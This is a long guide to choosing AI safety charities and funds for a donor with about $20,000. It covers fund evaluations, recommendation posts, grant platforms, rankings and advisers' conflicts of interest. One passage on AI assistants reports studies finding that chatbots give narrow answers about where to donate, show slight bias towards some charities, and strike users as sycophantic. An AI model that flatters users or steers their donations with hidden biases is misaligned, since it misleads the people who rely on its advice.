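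For one technical grant, Longview consulted two well-qualified advisers and the previous funder, and made part of the money conditional on first-year results. Townsend found no gap in the reasoning but lacked the expertise to check most of the premises. An older grant was easier to judge because its results were public. The grantee did as well as Longview had forecast, or better. Townsend checked this because Longview's own follow-up hadn't fully done so. Other investigations were less thorough, and forecasts were optional.

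Giving What We Can had a conflict of interest because it was evaluating a fund it had started in 2022. It had also asked Longview to choose the grants, and had written the launch announcement and the grant reports. Townsend disclosed the conflict with unusual frankness, near the top of the report and again where it affected the conclusions, but disclosure did not remove it. Townsend also blamed Giving What We Can for the one-sided public reports. Partway through the evaluation, Giving What We Can handed the fund's communications to Longview, but both organisations still belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures. The people who reviewed the draft came from Founders Pledge and Effective Giving, which work in the same small field.

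Townsend concluded that Longview had solid processes and that its grants were "plausibly highly cost-effective". He recommended Longview's fund partly because he knew of no clearly better option, though he hadn't yet looked at Founders Pledge's fund. He thought the Long-Term Future Fund had more room to improve its processes but was more likely than Longview's fund to pay for projects that other funders wouldn't have supported. Giving What We Can couldn't tell where an extra dollar would do more good, so it split its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between the two. The evaluation is therefore decent evidence that Longview was careful, but weak evidence of how much good its grants did.

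Giving What We Can relied on its 2023 evaluations of two funds until both closed. It won't apply its verdict on one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, because the team and scope have changed. EA Funds has agreed to an evaluation of the new fund in early 2027. Giving What We Can says it may find no fund it can rely on, in which case its researchers would probably choose grants themselves.

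### Who the grantmakers are

In 2025, the head of a Washington advocacy group took a census of AI safety grantmaking staff at five funders: Coefficient Giving, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It relied on LinkedIn profiles and official biographies. One person had spent a decade in a senior fundraising job at mainstream charities, three had worked at mainstream nonprofits for a few years, and two had briefly held unrelated jobs at such places. None of them had made grants outside effective altruism. (A Longview grantmaker had done so for a decade at the Carnegie Corporation, but works on nuclear weapons.)

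The critic argued that this insularity explains why the funders don't use written scoring systems. The critic used to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing the flats it had promised and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. Applicants knew the rules in advance and could see why they lost. All five AI safety funders had turned down the critic's group, mostly with little explanation, and the group had stopped operating. The critic therefore has a motive to complain, but also knows first-hand how little applicants are told.

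One grantmaker replied that groups would game any published target, for instance by holding hundreds of pointless meetings with congressional staff. The critic proposed scoring the quality of the meetings as well, and letting grantmakers overrule the total score if they explain why. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functioning fund has formal criteria, but the critic's examples from other foundations show that some do. *Closing the LTFF* offers a stronger defence. The fund deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organisations, because it thought full-time grantmakers would develop a shallower understanding of the field.

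Experience with homelessness grants may not help much with AI safety, where there is no equivalent of counting flats. The census also doesn't show that outside experience leads to better grants. But a written list of criteria would let donors see what a fund values, even if the scores were rough. EA Funds has since hired someone from a different background. Loïc Watine, its director since January, previously led research, policy and grantmaking teams at Innovations for Poverty Action, which runs trials of anti-poverty programmes.

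Formal scoring doesn't guarantee that reviewers will agree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health and compared 43 experts' assessments of 25 real applications. Two ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different ones. Although the reviewers had identical instructions, they also disagreed about how much a given set of strengths and weaknesses should affect the score.

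The National Institutes of Health had eventually funded all 25 projects, some after revisions, so the study shows that experts struggle to rank good applications. It didn't test whether they can spot bad ones. Reviewers at AI safety funds see plenty of weak applications and probably agree more about those. On close calls, there is no reason to expect them to do better than the health reviewers, and they may do worse because they also disagree about how AI will develop.

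The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 results look like an extreme case. One group of recommenders put $1,561,000 into the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from highly advanced AI, while the main group put in $46,000. These figures aren't ratings, though, and some of the gap may exist because one group had already funded the institute. In the invented example above, Ben gave the lab nothing because Ana had already paid, even though he valued its first $20,000 most.

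If decisions on good projects are this noisy, a donor shouldn't think much less of a fund for missing one project they like. Luck evens out somewhat over a hundred grants, but a regrantor who has made only five could look brilliant or hopeless by chance, so their written reasons are better evidence than their list of grants.

### Questions to ask a fund

Townsend's appendix starts with what a fund values and assumes, because a fund whose worldview the donor rejects won't make the grants the donor wants, however careful its work. The other questions in this list are based on the problems above. A fund may not answer all of them for a $20,000 gift, but its published reports should cover some.

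- How does the fund expect AI to go wrong, and how soon? Which projects does it rule out because of that?
- Who makes the final decision, how many people look at each application, and for how long?
- What was the best argument against the largest recent grant, and why did the fund make it anyway?
- Can the donor see the reasoning behind one rejection, with the names removed?
- What would the next $20,000 pay for, and who would pay if the donor didn't?
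- Does the fund make forecasts about its grants, and does it check them when a grantee isn't asking for more money?
- Which grants can't it make for legal or reputational reasons?
- How long do applicants wait, and how much money is the fund holding unspent?
- Do managers step aside when a friend or colleague applies?
- If the managers leave, who decides what happens to the money?

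## Reading published donation recommendations

A donor who doesn't want to let a fund decide can use someone else's research. The hypothetical donor with $20,000 can justify about 14 hours of work, which is enough to read several recommendation posts and check one entry properly, but not to survey the field. Posts that look alike can be based on very different work, such as years of reading research papers or an hour or two on each organisation's website.

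### Larks's yearly reviews

From 2016 to 2021, Larks tried to do for AI safety donors roughly what a securities analyst does for investors. For the last review, Larks weighed the research each organisation had produced between December 2020 and November 2021 against its budget. Larks also compared reserves with budgets to see how urgently each organisation needed money.

Output per dollar is an average over past spending, so it is a poor guide to the value of a marginal donation. The check on reserves partly corrects for this. In 2021 the Centre for the Governance of AI had about $3.5 million in cash, enough for two to three years, and wasn't actively seeking donations. Oxford University had temporarily banned its Future of Humanity Institute from fundraising. Larks thought well of both groups' research, but neither had an urgent use for donations that winter.

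Larks made a subjective choice of which research to judge. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley produced so many papers that Larks covered only a sample of those that seemed most interesting. Larks warned that this understated the centre's output compared with that of a small group that had published one report, which the review could cover in full. The method also suited research groups better than campaigners, whose main results aren't papers.

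In August 2022, Larks announced an end to the reviews. They took a lot of time, Larks had accumulated many conflicts of interest, and large donors now funded the field much better than before. Larks thought a small donor was left with three kinds of organisation:

- Large ones that Coefficient Giving or the FTX cryptocurrency exchange's foundation supported. Funging there was close to total, so any of them would do.
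- Large ones that those funders had rejected. A small donor who disagreed was probably wrong.
- Small ones those funders hadn't heard of. Larks probably couldn't help with these either.

Some readers wanted the reviews to continue. One thought the reviews were now mainly useful for changing big funders' minds. Another thought the total benefit might be higher than ever, because people in the field were making more decisions.

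FTX went bankrupt three months later, so the field was less well funded than Larks had thought. The second case also assumes that large funders turn organisations down because the work is poor, but they sometimes have other reasons.

### Lists by grant recommenders

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, described several such reasons in late 2024, after serving as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, provided more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety but had stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and the community around the discussion site LessWrong. Todd guessed that the affected organisations had access to only about a quarter of the available money. He estimated that in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round,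 these organisations had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other applicants. If he was right, a donor could do unusually well by backing the best project that had narrowly missed funding.

Todd made nine suggestions, some covering several organisations, and said they weren't blanket recommendations. He said the fund had granted $250,000 to the main organisation of SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and that he would have been happy to see it get $1 million. He also expected others to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which would be about now.

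*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) covers far more organisations and combines what Mowshowitz learned in the fund's 2024 and 2025 rounds. He sorts them by his confidence and by how much money they need. High confidence means he knows enough to be sure the organisation is at least a good pick. Medium or low confidence means the donor should do more checking, often only because he ran out of time. He still considers low confidence high praise, since most organisations would not come close to making the list.

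The funding bands are wide. "Low" means that less than about $250,000 would probably meet the whole need, "medium" means $250,000 to $2 million, and "high" means the organisation could use more than $2 million. A $20,000 gift would cover at least 8% of a low need but at most 1% of a high one.

A donor needs to read both the confidence and the funding labels. Mowshowitz lists the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, with high confidence but a funding need of "None Right Now", because private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already given it enough for the medium term. He still thinks it deserves money as a reward for past work, but someone who wants to pay for new work would do better to look elsewhere or ask whether its finances have changed.

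He says he spent well over the required hours in both rounds and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. Even a recommender who spent 90 hours, three times this year's suggested 30, would have less than two hours for each of 50 proposals.

An organisation's absence from the list is hard to interpret. Mowshowitz silently leaves out organisations he considers a poor use of extra money even within their own area, and those he thinks would be hurt by his honest opinion. He also removes any that ask him to. Others are missing because he doesn't know them or didn't have time to become confident about them. A donor considering an unlisted organisation should therefore not treat its absence as a rejection.

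Mowshowitz didn't have time to write a 2026 edition, so he published *Giving Tuesday* (2026) on 1 December instead. It opens with a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, his own policy group, which mostly works on American shipping law. It then covers his top picks and the wider field, with a focus on Lightcone Commons. Lightcone Commons has since finished its first round and published a report on its website of what it funded. Anyone using the 2025 list can check that report for recent grants to the same organisations.

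### Accounts of personal giving

Michael Dickens explains more of his reasoning than most. For *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), he listed every organisation he could find that worked on AI policy and reviewed 28 of them, spending one to two hours on each. The total of 28 to 56 hours is at least double what the $20,000 donor can justify. He stopped investigating an organisation as soon as he found a reason not to donate to it, so some entries lack obvious information, and he didn't show his drafts to the organisations.

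Unlike Mowshowitz, he names the organizations he wouldn't fund, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that had received $105 million from Coefficient Giving. He judged its research mostly tangential to the risk of extinction. He also attaches probabilities to many of his claims, so readers can see how confident he is in each of them.

His newest post, *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), covers only his top candidates and a few open questions. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, a group that lobbies for a halt to the most advanced AI development and organises protests.

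In *My 2025 donations so far* (2025), Richard Ngo reports about $460,000 in donations, of which $100,000 was Manifund's money. He had sold some OpenAI shares for the first time, and his personal giving was more than ten times that of any earlier year. He first tried to donate on behalf of the AI safety community, but came to prefer projects he was unusually excited about, because he controls only a tiny part of the community's money. This approach is sensible for Ngo, but it makes his choices poor ones to copy, because many of them depend on knowledge of particular people that a stranger doesn't have.

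The most recent round-up is *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 25 November 2026). Gates says at the top that the organisations wrote most of the summaries themselves, that nobody independently checked their claims, and that including a group doesn't mean endorsing it. The summaries are a quick way to find out what grassroots groups do and want, but they aren't evidence that the groups do their work well.

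Staff at large funders also publish picks. For 2025, staff at Coefficient Giving chose METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR reportedly turns down money from Good Ventures to look neutral, which makes it a natural suggestion for outside donors.

### How the posts compare

| | Larks, 2021 | Mowshowitz, 2025 | Dickens, 2024 and 2025 | Todd, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | "Very time consuming" | Well over the fund's required hours | 1–2 hours per organisation in 2024 | Not stated |
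| Private information | Some finances | Grant applications | Little | Grant applications |
| Coverage | Research organisations | AI safety and some other causes | Mostly AI policy and advocacy | Nine suggestions |
| Worldview | Puts AI risk first | Explained, but tells readers to use their own | Argued at length | Fill gaps left by the largest funder |
| Negative findings | Yes, paper by paper | Worst cases left out | Yes, by name | Few |

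Mowshowitz and Dickens probably spent similar amounts of time on a typical organisation, but they had different information. As a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Mowshowitz could read budgets and plans that organisations had written for it. Dickens emailed Palisade Research, one of his favourites, about its finances and got no reply. He inferred from the fund's public list of further opportunities that Palisade could use more money, so his post reflects the fund's judgement, as its recommenders' posts do.

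Dickens is the most open about mistakes. His 2025 post has a changelog with two dated corrections, one to his description of an organisation and one to his explanation of how a donation match works. After publishing the 2024 post, he learned that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also talks to policymakers. He raised his opinion of it but left it in fifth place. Mowshowitz offered to correct entries until at least the end of 2025, though he usually couldn't discuss them further. A visible correction is mildly reassuring because it means somebody who knew the facts read the entry and the author listened.

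### Technical research or policy advocacy

The recommendations differ most on what kind of work to fund. Dickens favours advocacy because he doesn't expect technical researchers to learn in time how to make a superhuman AI safe. He also thinks donors have neglected policy work much more than research.

He built a rough model of this in 2024. It treats a donation to research like a vote, which matters only if the result is close. If making AI safe costs far more than the world will spend, a little extra money almost certainly changes nothing. His median guesses were a cost of $100 billion and spending of $1 billion, but he was so unsure of both figures that there was some chance spending would match the cost. The model made policy donations about three times as cost-effective as research donations. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, and it fell below one if researchers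 had close to an even chance of succeeding without government help.

Dickens decided to fund policy before he built the model. He says that if the model had disagreed with him, he would have changed it, and that he would have changed his beliefs only if he couldn't find a reasonable way to make it fit. The model is therefore a good guide to what his view depends on but gives little independent support for it. It also assumes that the world will only ever spend $1 billion on AI safety. That looks out of date, because Coefficient Giving plans to spend $1 billion on catastrophic risks this year alone, though not all of it on AI.

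A donor who accepts that policy work is a better use of money than research might still not choose to fund protests. Dickens wants a worldwide ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe. He thinks this plan is unlikely to work but is less bad than the others. He admits he has no strong argument for why it is the least bad, writing "It just seems true to me."

A reader of the 2024 post made the best case against Dickens. The reader argued that the outcome might depend on how much of their computing power AI companies give to safety research at a critical moment, and that executives may give less if they associate safety with people who campaign against them. Dickens replied that the argument relied on several strong assumptions, including that the safety problem is fairly easy and that executives are open to persuasion, but he said it had made him more uncertain. A year later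 he was slightly more confident in a pause, largely because he thought it would also help with problems such as misuse of AI.

Mowshowitz divides the field differently. He sees the highest value in organisations that push company or government policy in the right direction, and in technical research outside the mainstream, such as mathematical work on how agents reason. In both rounds he gave low priority to training new people, because he expected other recommenders to cover it. So a training programme might be missing from his list mainly because he left that area to others, rather than because of its quality.

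These premises lead to different recommendations about METR. Todd called it perhaps the leading group of its kind, and Coefficient Giving's staff picked it. Dickens listed it among the organisations he might fund if he had a lot more money. He thinks tests for dangerous abilities are useful if governments plan to stop AI development when a test turns up something alarming, but he wants them to stop it now. So he could agree with METR's supporters about the quality of its tests and still not donate.

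The other is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, a conference venue in Berkeley and Lightcone Commons. Mowshowitz, who discloses long-standing ties to it, calls it his clear first choice in any category. Dickens explained with made-up numbers why it wasn't his:

1. Suppose there are ten kinds of AI safety work, each producing one unit of good on average.
2. Lightcone makes all ten 20% better, which adds two units.
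3. Well-chosen policy work produces five units.

Lightcone then ranks above the average project but below good policy work. If the donor thinks good policy work produces only 1.5 units, Lightcone ranks above that too.

A donor can use this before reading any entries. Someone who thinks researchers have about an even chance of solving the problem without government help should start from a different list, even if every fact in Dickens's list is correct.

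### Checking one entry

For an entry that survives this, a donor should find out five things:

1. What did the author check, and what did they take on trust?
2. When did they check it?
3. Who are they, and what do they know about this kind of work?
4. What did they compare the organisation with?
5. Does it still need the money?

Dickens's 2025 entry on PauseAI US is a good one to try, since he backed it with $40,000.

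Dickens had reviewed the best studies he could find on whether protests work, and thought the evidence was stronger than he had expected. But the good studies looked at nationwide protests, and he found no good evidence on small ones. PauseAI US's protests had no big visible effect in the year before he wrote. He had predicted this, but still counted it slightly against them. He thought most of their value came from a small chance that they would grow very large. He had also analyzed the cost-effectiveness of letter-writing campaigns, which he thought might be the group's most important activity. He found its lobbying successes hard to judge.

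He published the post in November 2025. One of his main reasons was that nobody else was running such campaigns, which could have changed since. Gates's round-up a year later covers a range of grassroots organisations, so the donor can check whether any of them now runs them.

Dickens says he isn't qualified to evaluate AI policy organisations, but he did it himself because he didn't trust anyone else enough to delegate. His own donations suggest that he is sincere, though he could still be wrong. One commenter on the 2024 post thought that PauseAI US was especially bad at avoiding actions that might backfire, and that donating to it did more harm than good. That exchange is worth reading before donating.

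He compared PauseAI US mainly with other groups that do advocacy or try to inform policymakers. Most of his charitable money was in a donor-advised fund, which can't pay for political work, so PauseAI US was his favourite only among the tax-deductible options. Among the non-deductible options, he tentatively favoured ControlAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, but he had too many open questions to rank those options properly. A donor who doesn't need the tax deduction could choose differently.

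**Whether it still needs money.** *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a donation appeal by the head of PauseAI US, gives a yearly budget of $440,000 and a target of raising $1 million for 2026. At that budget, $20,000 would cover about two and a half weeks. Gates, who founded a grassroots group and so isn't a neutral judge, calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded area of AI safety and says that money would help most within weeks. Neither source shows whether PauseAI US reached its target. The quickest way to find out is to ask, since the appeal invites anyone considering giving more than $1,000 to get in touch.

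So the entry holds up fairly well for a donor who already believes that governments should halt advanced AI and that public pressure could help. That donor has perhaps two hours of work left, mostly checking the group's current finances and reading the criticism. A donor without those beliefs can stop at the fourth question.

Mowshowitz would object to giving the fifth too much weight. If donors pay only when a project would otherwise collapse, he argues, organisations learn to leave their best work at risk of losing funding and secure the rest. He thinks a little overfunding is fine because it saves staff from constant fundraising. His argument is reasonable for a $20,000 donation to a group that has nearly met its target, but less persuasive for a group that already has three years of reserves.

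### How much money the posts move

The clearest evidence is a comment under Todd's list from a reader who wrote that the list had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so that they could donate quickly. The comment is unusually specific because the reader compares the sale with what they would have done without the post. They didn't say which organisations would get the money.

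A reader of Dickens's 2025 post said that his posts, especially the previous year's, had inspired a large part of their giving. They had donated almost $30,000 over the past year, 70% of it to AI policy organisations. That is about $21,000, roughly half of what Dickens gave in a year. Most of the policy money went to Palisade, which had been Dickens's fourth choice in 2024, so the reader didn't simply copy him. The reader wasn't sure where the money would have gone without his posts.

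The two grateful comments show that a single post can redirect more than the invented donor's whole $20,000, even when its author spent only an hour or two on each organisation. They can't show how much money such posts redirect in total, because readers who gave nothing rarely write to say so and the largest donors may not comment in public.

The sums may soon be much larger. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares, and Pollard reports that nonprofits are preparing to grow because they expect money from the company and its staff. By next spring, when many employees will be able to give, the 2025 lists by Mowshowitz and Dickens will be well over a year old and Todd's will be more than two. Some organisations on them will no longer need the money, and others will have plans several times larger than the ones these writers looked at.

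## Finding candidates on public platforms and rankings

A donor who wants newer candidates than the recommendation posts offer, or who disagrees with those posts, has to build a list and then narrow it. Nottingham (2025) spent about 20 hours trying this and described each step in *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, including the one where she got stuck.

### From 50 organisations to six

Nottingham started with more than 50 organisations, too many to evaluate at once. She considered splitting them into technical and policy groups, but found it more useful to sort them by the purpose of their work. She used "guarding" for work meant to stop companies from building or releasing an AI model until it is safe, including safety tests and campaigns for stricter rules, and "robustness" for work meant to make the models themselves safe. She picked the robustness organisations that were thinking about superintelligent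 AI, mainly because their research is hard for outsiders to judge and few people had evaluated it.

That left 13 organisations, which she put in a table showing whether each one took donations online, was publicly asking for them, was on Manifund, and had fewer than ten full-time staff. Eleven took donations online, but only six were asking for them: the Center for AI Safety, Simplex, Orthogonal, Coordinal Research, Luthien and CORAL. Nottingham was "pretty unsure" how to rank these six and didn't try.

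The table could not have helped her rank the six groups, because none of its four columns indicates whether the research is good. A donor can fill them all in from an organisation's website in a few minutes. To judge the research, she would have had to read it or find people who had, and most of the groups were small and new.

The list also depended on where she looked. Five of the six had sought money on Manifund, and she found Coordinal and Luthien only because they had. She thought she had probably missed others. The table also soon went out of date. It lists Transluce, a research lab, as not taking online donations and not being on Manifund, but by March 2026 Transluce had a proposal there and four people had given it $10,000 each.

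Copying Nottingham's approach would take longer than the hypothetical donor's 14 hours, leaving no time for real checking. Spending three or four hours on the list of candidates is more sensible.

### Manifund's proposals

Anyone can post a proposal on Manifund, and ordinary donors can fund and comment on it alongside the regrantors. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists the grants from its regranting programme and the reasons for them. As of this summer, the programme had made 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million in total, or about $15,000 per grant. Between April 2025 and June 2026 it paid out about $2 million, more than half of it to eight projects.

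The comments on Manifund are the most useful part for a donor building a list. Forethought, which researches how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, raised $365,000 from five regrantors, including $200,000 from Neel Nanda, who wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply. A common worry about Manifund is adverse selection, meaning that the projects still asking for money may be worse than average because well-informed funders have already funded the good ones. A project that was invited to apply is less likely to be one those funders passed over. Nanda also backed a blogging fellowship run by the magazine *Asterisk*, and said he thought other funders had overlooked it.

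Other comments deserve less weight than they first seem to. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young group in Sydney, and wrote that his view of it was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". A donor who read this and later heard one of those colleagues praise Lyptus would be hearing the same opinion twice.

Most comments come from people who gave, so a page can look uniformly positive even if twenty others read the proposal and decided not to give. Many projects never get an informed comment, and Nottingham found that donors often had only the project's own appeal to go on, sometimes along with the fact that nobody else had funded it. She suggested a sidebar for expert opinions, a way to leave feedback anonymously, and one-click labels such as "Right idea, wrong team". She also wanted Manifund to ask every project why it hadn't found money elsewhere, a question donors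 can also ask in a comment. Manifund planned to adopt some of these ideas.

Manifund also runs *Trace*, a database for looking up who has already funded an organisation. It gathers records of AI safety grants from public sources and has separate pages for funders and recipients. It can't include unannounced gifts, so an organisation with no grants in Trace may still have plenty of money.

### Profiles and a grant round on grantmaking.ai

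A project appears on Manifund when somebody asks for money for it. grantmaking.ai, which launched this year, is meant to list every organisation, project and independent researcher working to prevent an AI catastrophe, whether or not they are raising funds. Brooks (2026) writes in *We’re building grantmaking.ai* that the team drafts each profile from public sources. Those profiled can then claim their profiles and add what outsiders can't see, such as how many months of cash they have left and where else they have applied for funding. Reviewers publish their top picks with reasons, and other users comment and endorse.

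The main audience is people with $100,000 to $10 million to give, but most of the information is open to everyone.

The team ran a $1 million grant round to attract its first projects and reviewers. Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, funded the round, which Brooks (2026) announced at the end of June in *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*. Of the total, $100,000 was for the best commenters to grant as they chose. The remaining $900,000 could fund 18 to 180 projects, at $5,000 to $50,000 each. Decisions were due by 28 July, but Manifund, which handles the payments, would accept late applications while money remained.

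A summary of who won is hard to find, but the winners promised brief public updates every quarter, so anyone funded in July should have posted a first one by now. These updates are worth looking for because a small project that has spent one grant is easier to judge than one that has only a plan.

In a reply under the launch post, one person answering applicants' questions wrote that there seemed to be plenty of money and "not enough great applicants". If that is still true, a good project on the site may be funded without the invented donor. An applicant had said that $5,000 was no use to them because they needed enough to leave their job. Brooks told them to ask for enough to do that as a minimum, for example $30,000 for six months. If the invented donor gave such a person $20,000 and nobody added the other $10,000, the project wouldn't start. The site had no system for conditional pledges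 at the time, so donors would have to arrange them among themselves.

### What the builders worry about

When a commenter asked about the downsides of listing a whole field, Brooks said that poor reviews could steer money to harmful projects, public criticism could hurt people, and applicants could game the site or turn it into a popularity contest. He thought all of these were manageable.

To handle criticism, he suggested having an AI screen the comments, or showing negative ones only to verified funders. Anyone who objected to being listed could ask to be left out. By the time of the grant round, the site had private comments from reviewers and funders, which donors could ask the team to see. Keeping these comments private protects applicants, but it also means that a project's public profile will probably look better than the full record. A donor close to choosing a project from the site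 should ask to see the private comments, even if they have only $20,000 to give.

He had less to say about popularity. The $100,000 for commenters gives people a reason to write useful reviews, but also to write whatever other users will like. The three reviewers could also see each other's scores. Brooks said the team had considered hiding the scores and might do so in future, which would make it easier to tell whether reviewers agreed independently or copied each other.

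Reviewers also overlap between platforms. This round's three reviewers, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, are all Manifund regrantors, so if Kidd likes a project on both sites, that is still only one person's opinion.

Brooks set out to solve several problems, including out-of-date information. He complained that donors have to email an organisation to find out whether it still needs money. Claimed profiles help only if their owners keep them current, and an organisation that has just met its target has little reason to announce it. The grant round asked applicants to report money from other funders, but only while the round lasted. Brooks expects AI assistants to keep profiles up to date eventually, but for now donors still have to email organisations to check.

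### Rankings by donors and voters

GiveWiki tried to rank projects by who had given to them. It scored donors on how well their past donations had turned out, and scored projects mainly on the scores of their donors. Suppose one donor with a score of 9 backs a lab, and four donors with scores of 2 each back a policy group. If a project's score were just the sum of its donors' scores, the lab would rank higher, 9 to 8.

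In late 2023, GiveWiki's ranking used data on 220 donors and 88 projects, nearly all of which worked at least partly on AI safety. FAR.AI ranked first, followed by the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva and the Alignment Research Center. The order meant little, because 22 projects had scores between 186 and 213, and GiveWiki's team thought the tenth project was probably hardly worse than the first.

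The bigger problem was that only 36 donors had supplied their own records, and most of the remaining data came from public lists of grants by large funds. GiveWiki admitted that its top three mostly showed which projects professional grantmakers liked. A donor looking for projects those grantmakers had missed would mostly have found ones they had already chosen, although GiveWiki did point out three projects that scored about 209 with little or no support from such funds. The scores also didn't account for whether a project still needed money. More than 50 donors, with over $700,000 between them, had said they wanted to follow the ranking, but that doesn't show how much they actually gave because of it. Three years later, the list is mostly useful as a source of project names.

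The Effective Altruism Forum's donation election lets every established user vote on how to split a shared pot of donations. Voters rank the candidates, and as each one is eliminated, its votes pass to those voters' next choices, until three remain. *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (Tremlett, 2025) reports that 314 people voted and 44 donated. The winners, the EA Animal Welfare Fund, the Shrimp Welfare Project and the Against Malaria Foundation, received about $15,200 between them, less than the invented donor has to give. None of the money went to AI safety.

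Votes didn't closely follow need either. The Shrimp Welfare Project reported no current funding gap, though it had ideas for using another $5 million to $10 million. It received the same amount as the Against Malaria Foundation, which had a $462 million gap. The voting guide, *Donation Election 2025*, also acknowledges that users could vote tactically because they could see the leaderboard while voting was open.

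The election is useful to an AI safety donor even if they ignore the result. To be eligible, an organisation had to publish a post about what it would do with extra money. These posts are dated and all address the same question, so they are quicker to compare than a set of websites.

### AI assistants

Many donors now start by asking a chatbot. Dunckelman and Pfeifer (2026), in *The New Nonprofit Visibility Gap*, argue that this leaves donors with fewer ways to find charities. A search engine used to return a long list of links, and a conscientious donor might have spent an hour reading ratings and annual reports.

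AI models can give a narrow range of answers about where to donate. In May, *The AIs seem like EAs* (2026) asked ten versions of leading models where they would give money if they had some. Each named two to five causes. All ten included effective global health charities, and eight put them first. Six mentioned the risk of an AI catastrophe, but none ranked it first.

The author later added a warning that the results depended on the wording more than expected. When the author's mother asked the free versions the question in her own words, the answers were less influenced by effective altruism. A commenter who began with a story about taking a child to hospital got no suggestions of that kind from Gemini. AI companies have also released newer models since then.

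Someone who asks a chatbot specifically about AI safety avoids the first problem, but the chatbot may mostly suggest well-known organisations, which often need small donations least. In a small test in January 2026, three chatbots asked for the best non-profits in Africa mostly listed the largest ones. ChatGPT also based much of its answer to a question about impactful charities on a single website of doubtful quality. Nobody seems to have properly tested whether chatbots answer questions about AI safety the same way.

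Models' answers may also be biased towards particular charities. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested whether answers shift depending on which cause a bet would send money to. Claude models' answers were slightly biased towards Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace and towards UNICEF over the Red Cross, while Gemini and GPT models showed no bias between charities. A donor wouldn't notice a bias like this in a single conversation. It would be sensible to ask models from two companies before ruling out an organisation that campaigns against one of those companies.

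Advice can be convincing without changing a donation decision. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people make a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants found the chatbots more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and more often gave reasons for their recommendations. But donation decisions didn't differ across the three groups. The experiment didn't involve AI safety charities, but it gives donors a reason not to treat feeling well advised as a sign that they have learned something.

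AI assistants are probably more useful for clerical work than for recommendations. A donor could give one the Manifund and Trace pages and ask it to fill in a table like Nottingham's, with a link and a date for every entry. This would save hours, and the donor could check a handful of the links to judge whether to trust the rest.

### Cutting the list to three to five

The numbers in this checklist are invented, for a donor with $20,000 and about four hours.

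1. **Pick one kind of work.** Nottingham compared 13 organisations with similar aims, and even that was hard. Comparing a protest group with a mathematics lab is harder.
2. **Collect about 30 names from places that work differently.** One recommendation post, Manifund, grantmaking.ai and an AI assistant would do. Note where each name came from.
3. **Remove any that aren't raising money or can't accept the gift.** Treat a funding figure more than six months old as unknown. Perhaps 14 remain.
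4. **Compare $20,000 with the target and the minimum.** Drop projects that need far more to start, unless other donors have committed the rest. Perhaps ten remain.
5. **Look for a specific reason from someone outside the organisation who knows the subject.** "Great team" isn't one. Count each person once, however many sites they post on. Perhaps six remain.
6. **Look each one up in Trace.** If a large funder has just made a grant, ask the organisation what it still can't afford.
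7. **Read the strongest criticism of each.** On grantmaking.ai, that includes asking for the private comments.
8. **Write one sentence on what the next $20,000 would pay for.** If that isn't possible, email the organisation, and drop it if the answer is vague. With four candidates left, the donor has about two and a half hours for each.

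## Checking an adviser's conflicts of interest

The donor with $20,000 has about four candidates left, and somebody has probably praised each of them. Those people may have a conflict of interest, meaning a tie of money, work or friendship that could bias their judgement. Such ties are common in AI safety because the field is small, and people who know an organisation well have often worked with it, taken money from the same funders or been friends with its staff for years. Larks gave accumulated conflicts as one reason for ending the yearly reviews. Giving What We Can evaluated a Longview fund that it had started itself.

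### Ties that advisers disclose

Mowshowitz discloses his ties in the entries of his 2025 list, so readers can compare them with his ratings. The list opens with a section called "Organizations that Are Literally Me", where he gives his highest confidence rating to both his policy group, Balsa Research, and his own blog. He also says that the blog doesn't need money and that he doesn't plan to take pay from Balsa unless donations grow a lot. This conflict is obvious, so it probably does little harm.

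His seat on the board of CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning, is harder to interpret. He rates CFAR highly too, and calls the conflict "direct and obvious", but adds that he joined because he thought the work was worthwhile. That is probably true of most board members, but being on the board makes it more awkward to change that opinion later.

He has several ties to Lightcone Infrastructure, his top pick. CFAR used to be Lightcone's parent organisation and still has some links to it, his writing appears on Lightcone's site LessWrong, and he has known everyone involved for a long time. Among the applications in the 2024 round where he had no conflict, he found the AI Futures Project's the most convincing, and a donor can give that judgement more weight.

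Advisers can also receive money from organisations they praise. The Good Ancestor Foundation, which prepares for disasters such as nuclear war, helps handle the funding for Mowshowitz's writing. He rates the foundation highly and tells readers to take the conflict into account. The funding comes from anonymous donors who, he says, never try to influence his decisions. He may well be right, but readers can't check whether any of those donors has a connection to an organisation on the list.

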